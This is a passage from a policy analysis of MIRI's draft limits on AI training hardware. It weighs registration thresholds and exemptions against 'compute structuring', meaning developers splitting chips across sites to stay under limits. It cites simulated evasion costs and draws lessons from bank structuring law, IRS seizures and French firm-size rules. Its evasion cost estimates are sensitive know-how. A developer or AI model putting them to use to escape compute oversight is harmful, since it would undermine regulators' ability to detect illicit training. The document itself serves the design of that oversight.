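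If only the speed limit rose, at most one of those nine universities would benefit, because at least eight already exceed the memory limit. Adelaide's 200 A100s, for example, equal 63 H100s in speed, just inside the suggested limit, but their 8,000 GB of memory is over the memory limit. Anyone who proposes a higher number of chips therefore also has to say what should happen to the memory limit.

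A compromise would keep the registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents and require relocation only above 64. Owners between those thresholds would report their chips but keep them on site, which would remove most of their costs. Inspectors could visit every 90 days, giving them two chances to catch a cluster of 64 before it completed a run of 10²⁴ operations. The limit on further training of existing models would be much harder to enforce this way, because an owner with 64 chips could exceed it in 18 days, between one visit and the next.

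## Splitting hardware to stay below the line

Splitting means dividing chips among sites or owners so that each part stays below a threshold. Any exemption by size creates an incentive to split, because the exemption applies to each part separately while the owner can use the total. MIRI's draft already forbids splitting, since chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are. The ban is hard to enforce because one part of a divided cluster looks much like a laboratory that owns two servers. A search for splitting therefore has to include people who are under the limit and have done nothing wrong.

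### The April 2026 study

In April 2026 MIRI published a summary of Robi Rahman's research into how much splitting could undermine its draft. Rahman reviewed the literature on distributed training, in which separate sites each train a copy of a model and periodically combine their results over the internet. He then built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger training runs.

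In the full report, which followed in May, Rahman assumes a well-funded developer with ordinary home internet connections and up to two years to finish. Each site stays within 16 H100-equivalents, and the authorities are actively searching. The simulator estimates how much of the chips' work would be useful compared with the same work in a single data centre:

useful operations = operations performed × efficiency × model-size factor.

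Efficiency is below 1 mainly because averaging many separately trained copies gives a worse result than training one. The model-size factor is below 1 when limited memory at each site forces the model to be too small for the amount of data. In a simulated run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the factors were 0.15 and 0.32, so the chips' work was about 5% as useful as it would have been in one place.

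Splitting was still affordable for a determined developer. Hardware costing $1.6 million could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and $3.8 billion could exceed 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. These prices account for the loss of efficiency but not for the model-size factor. The model from the $3.8 billion run would be only as good as one trained in a data centre with about a fifth as many operations, so a developer who wanted a leading model would have to spend more.

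Rahman proposed the memory test in response. According to MIRI, it nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites, because each site can hold fewer chips. The test mainly affects runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. In the May report, the cheapest set-ups for passing either figure already fit within the memory limit, so the test would not make them more expensive.

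MIRI also expects the number of sites to expose an illicit network, because technicians would need to visit tens of thousands of them and no one could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs, but in the simulation, passing 10²⁴ operations takes only two sites, and passing 10²⁵ takes a few dozen without the memory test. A whistleblower is less certain to come forward at that scale, so authorities would depend more on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

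These results could change as methods improve. After Rahman built the simulator, another group trained a model called Covenant-72B over the internet. The group compressed the data sent between sites about nine times as much as he had assumed, with negligible loss of quality, and he updated the simulator to match. In July, MIRI described the costs of evasion as unappealing but not prohibitive, and concluded that hardware limits need other measures alongside them.

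*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman's results support part of the objection, since they show that splitting works in principle. But they also show that splitting wastes most of the hardware in large runs, which gives authorities more purchases to find.

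### Who pays for the memory test

The burden of the memory test falls largely on owners of old or slow hardware, such as the University of Sydney, the old mining farm and perhaps someone with three Mac Studios. MIRI's drafters wanted rules lenient enough that ordinary individuals would never break them by accident, and covering the Macs would defeat that aim. Nobody has counted the lawful owners affected, so we don't know how many of them the regime would burden for each illicit run it made more expensive.

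The minimum speed of two H100-equivalents suggested for home computers would also exempt the mining farm, at little risk. To reach the same total speed, an evader using that exemption would need at least eight times as many sites as one using sites of 16 H100-equivalents. The minimum would not exempt Sydney, whose chips were much faster in total.

Honest owners below both limits would also bear some of the burden. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could order inspections at random or on suspicion. Rahman points out that even after finding one site, the authority might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger network. Inspectors might therefore want to examine a small laboratory's internet traffic, and the laboratory would have to convince them that its chips were not linked to others elsewhere.

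### Cash deposits below $10,000

Kryś, Sharma and Egan call the splitting of AI training "compute structuring", after the banking term for breaking up cash transactions to avoid a report to the government. American law has dealt with structuring in banking for decades, and its record shows that efforts to stop splitting can harm honest people.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a level the Treasury set in 1972. Since 1987 they have also had to add up the cash that one person deposits or withdraws in a day, across all branches and cash machines. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that this requirement had raised banks' spending on staff and computer systems. One large bank recorded who made each transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones brought the day's total above $10,000, and other banks did so for every transaction.

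The sales monitoring in MIRI's notes would begin at a sixteenth of the registration limit. That is proportionally almost as low as the bank's $500 starting point for collecting information, which was a twentieth of the reporting level.

Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers that Orrick (2026) describes, but GAO found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. If the Treasury had raised the $10,000 reporting threshold with inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. The Senate Banking Committee's *STREAMLINE Act* would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when members of both parties pressed the Treasury to change it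 (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

Banks can exempt some regular business customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and money than filing the reports. To exempt a petrol station that also transfers money, for example, a bank has to confirm that ineligible activities bring in no more than half of the station's revenue. An exemption for render farms that also do some AI work could go unused for the same reason. If a studio had to document every job to qualify, registering might take less time and money.

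### Seizures from small businesses

Structuring is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. The government must prove that the customer broke up transactions to avoid a report and knew that banks report larger ones. It does not have to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court required that proof in 1994 because the law said "willfully", but Congress then removed the word.

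The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this law to seize money through civil forfeiture, which requires no criminal conviction. A 2017 audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, examined a random sample of seizures from the fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases, and it was lawful in 252 of them (91%). Businesses owned the money in 210 of those. Excluding 21 cases that involved tax violations, the auditors found that the government had kept $17.1 million from owners with no other apparent offence.

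Agents mostly relied on the pattern of deposits, and usually interviewed the owner only after seizing the money. The ABA Banking Journal reports that some owners said they kept deposits small because of insurance requirements or concerns about their safety. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 cases, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered them. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* describes the seizure of $33,000 from a restaurant owner in Iowa and $446,000 from a sweet and snack wholesaler on Long Island. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money took the case as far as a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

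The agencies also had a financial reason to pursue these cases. State and local police forces that helped could claim part of the proceeds, and received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

After criticism in the press, the IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented some of the owners, helped others apply for refunds. The firm's *Beyond Taxes* reports that the IRS returned more than $9.9 million to 174 owners.

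Congress voted unanimously in 2019 to make the change permanent, according to the Institute for Justice's *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019). Under the *Taxpayer First Act*, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. The agency must try to notify owners within 30 days. If an owner requests a hearing, a court normally has another 30 days to find probable cause that structuring took place and that one of those conditions applies. Without that finding, the owner gets the money back.

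A chip law could use much the same limits. An owner with 16 H100s in each of two offices isn't necessarily splitting a cluster, so before confiscating the chips, the authority could be required to have evidence that they were used together or for prohibited training. The owner could also have a right to a quick hearing. Any money from confiscated chips should go to the general budget, so that inspectors have no financial reason to prefer easy cases.

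MIRI could reasonably want faster action, because an illicit training run could finish before a court ruled. Temporarily switching off suspect chips would address that danger without taking anyone's property. A shutdown would still be expensive for a firm with only two servers, so the authority should have to compensate owners whose chips turned out to be lawful.

### French firms with 49 workers

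A threshold can also change behaviour without anyone breaking the law. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 workers. The firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report every employment contract to the government each month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies the effect using tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

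They found many firms with just under 50 workers and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching. About 12% of firms with 49 workers still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those that started with 47. Firms just below the line were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that, for a manufacturer with n workers, the rules cost about

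0.023n − 0.94 average annual wages

once n reaches 50. The total therefore jumps from zero to about 0.21 of a year's wage, or €6,700, when the firm hires its 50th worker. Each later worker adds 2.3% of a wage, or about €730. The jump makes it unprofitable for some firms to grow slightly beyond the line, and the model predicts that firms either stay at 49 or grow to at least 59. If the cost rose gradually instead, by €730 for the 50th worker and each one after, a firm would stop at 49 only if its next worker was barely worth hiring. A gradual rise therefore produces less bunching than a sudden one.

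The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Both figures include the burden on all larger firms, and the first also includes the resulting unemployment, so bunching accounts for only part of the loss. The figures don't carry over to chips. France also has a lower threshold, at 10 workers, where firms must make social security payments monthly instead of quarterly and pay a higher training tax. Garicano and colleagues found that these milder duties cost manufacturers almost nothing for each additional worker, so a low threshold does little damage if the duties above it are light.

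Some French firms may also have split into subsidiaries. When Garicano and colleagues counted each corporate group as one firm, the drop at 50 workers was smaller, which is consistent with some splitting. But independent firms also bunched just below 50, so splitting can't explain the whole pattern. Dividing a firm also means that each part needs separate accounts and the owner loses some control.

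### The cost of the next server

The cost estimates in the section on other registers show how large the jump would be for chips. For example, an owner with two H100 servers, exactly at MIRI's limit, might want to buy a third for $400,000.

| Duties that begin with the third server | Cost in the first year | Share of the third server's price |
|---|---|---|
| All duties, including relocation | $39,100 | 9.8% |
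| The same duties, but servers stay where they are | $7,600 | 1.9% |
| A yearly notice | $456 | 0.1% |

Under the full duties, the owner might well decide to stay at 16 chips. MIRI might not mind, since fewer chips would then be outside the largest facilities. But if hundreds of honest owners stayed at exactly 16 chips, evasion would be harder to detect. An inspector could infer little from that number, and treating it as suspicious would repeat the mistake the IRS made with small deposits.

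A higher threshold would still create a jump in cost. Suppose owners had to move their chips to a declared facility only if they had more than 64 H100s, and a firm with eight servers bought a ninth. Moving and hosting all nine would cost about $94,600 in the first year, or 24% of the new server's price. If the firm had to move only the ninth server, the cost would be about $10,500, or 2.6%. Under that rule, no owner would have more than 64 chips outside a declared facility, and the incentive to stop at 64 would be much weaker. The drafters would need to specify that moving part of a cluster into a declared facility doesn't count as splitting it to evade the rules.

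### Comparing the designs

Each way of sparing small owners leaves a different opening for evasion. The judgements in the table assume a threshold near 16 H100-equivalents.

| Design | Burden it removes | Evasion it permits | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by quantity | All registration duties for owners below the limit | Dividing chips among sites or companies | Sales records added up by ultimate owner, and inspections based on evidence |
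| Exemption by type of owner | All duties for the chosen institutions, none for similar ones | Outsiders using an exempt institution's chips | Records of outside users and their computing time |
| Exemption by type of hardware | Most duties for gamers, studios and owners of old cards | Using many exempt cards in place of AI chips | Reports of bulk sales, and regular review of the exempt list |
| Exemption by use | Some monitoring, but owners must document the use | Switching to AI training between visits | Readings of power and memory use, and occasional visits |
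| Light notice below full duties | Relocation and most paperwork | False entries, or prohibited training between visits | Comparison with sales records, and spot checks |
| Reporting by sellers instead of owners | Nearly all of the owner's paperwork | Buying from several sellers, or second-hand | Totals shared among sellers, and reports of private resales |
| One registration per institution | Repeated filing by separate laboratories | Leaving a group's machines off the list | Purchase records and sample inspections |

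The light notice seems the best choice for owners slightly above the limit, because it removes most of the cost and keeps the chips on the register. The other exemptions leave some chips unlisted or depend on checks that cost nearly as much as registration. The notice suits clusters that would need many months to complete a banned run, since inspectors would visit only occasionally.

Exemptions based on how chips are used may become easier to check. According to MIRI's July summary, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari have developed a program that recognises AI training from a chip's power consumption, memory use and similar measurements, without reading the data. Inspectors could then check a render farm without seeing its unreleased films. But the farm would have to let someone collect the measurements, and inspectors would need assurance that nobody had altered them.

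Reporting by sellers does most to reduce owners' paperwork, but it shifts the burden to shops and reduces their customers' privacy. It also misses chips that people already own, so owners would still have to make a first declaration. It would work best for data-centre chips. For graphics cards, a low reporting threshold would produce many unread reports, as bank reporting does now.

A single registration would suit universities, where one office could file for every laboratory. The form should still list each site separately, because an inspector would struggle with a single total for a large university. GAO found that investigators had a similar problem with cash reports that combined many unrelated people, and one bank had encountered reports with more than 750 parties.

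Splitting hardware among companies is harder to detect than splitting it among buildings, because an authority has to know who controls each company. The federal register of company owners could have helped, but the government exempted American companies from it. GAO warned in May 2026 that the exemption may let the risks from shell companies continue, because states differ in the ownership information they require.

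Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). If they lose, a chip authority would have to collect beneficial ownership information from buyers itself. It could ask only companies that bought several H100-equivalents or more, which would spare most small firms but let anyone willing to split purchases among many companies avoid the requirement.
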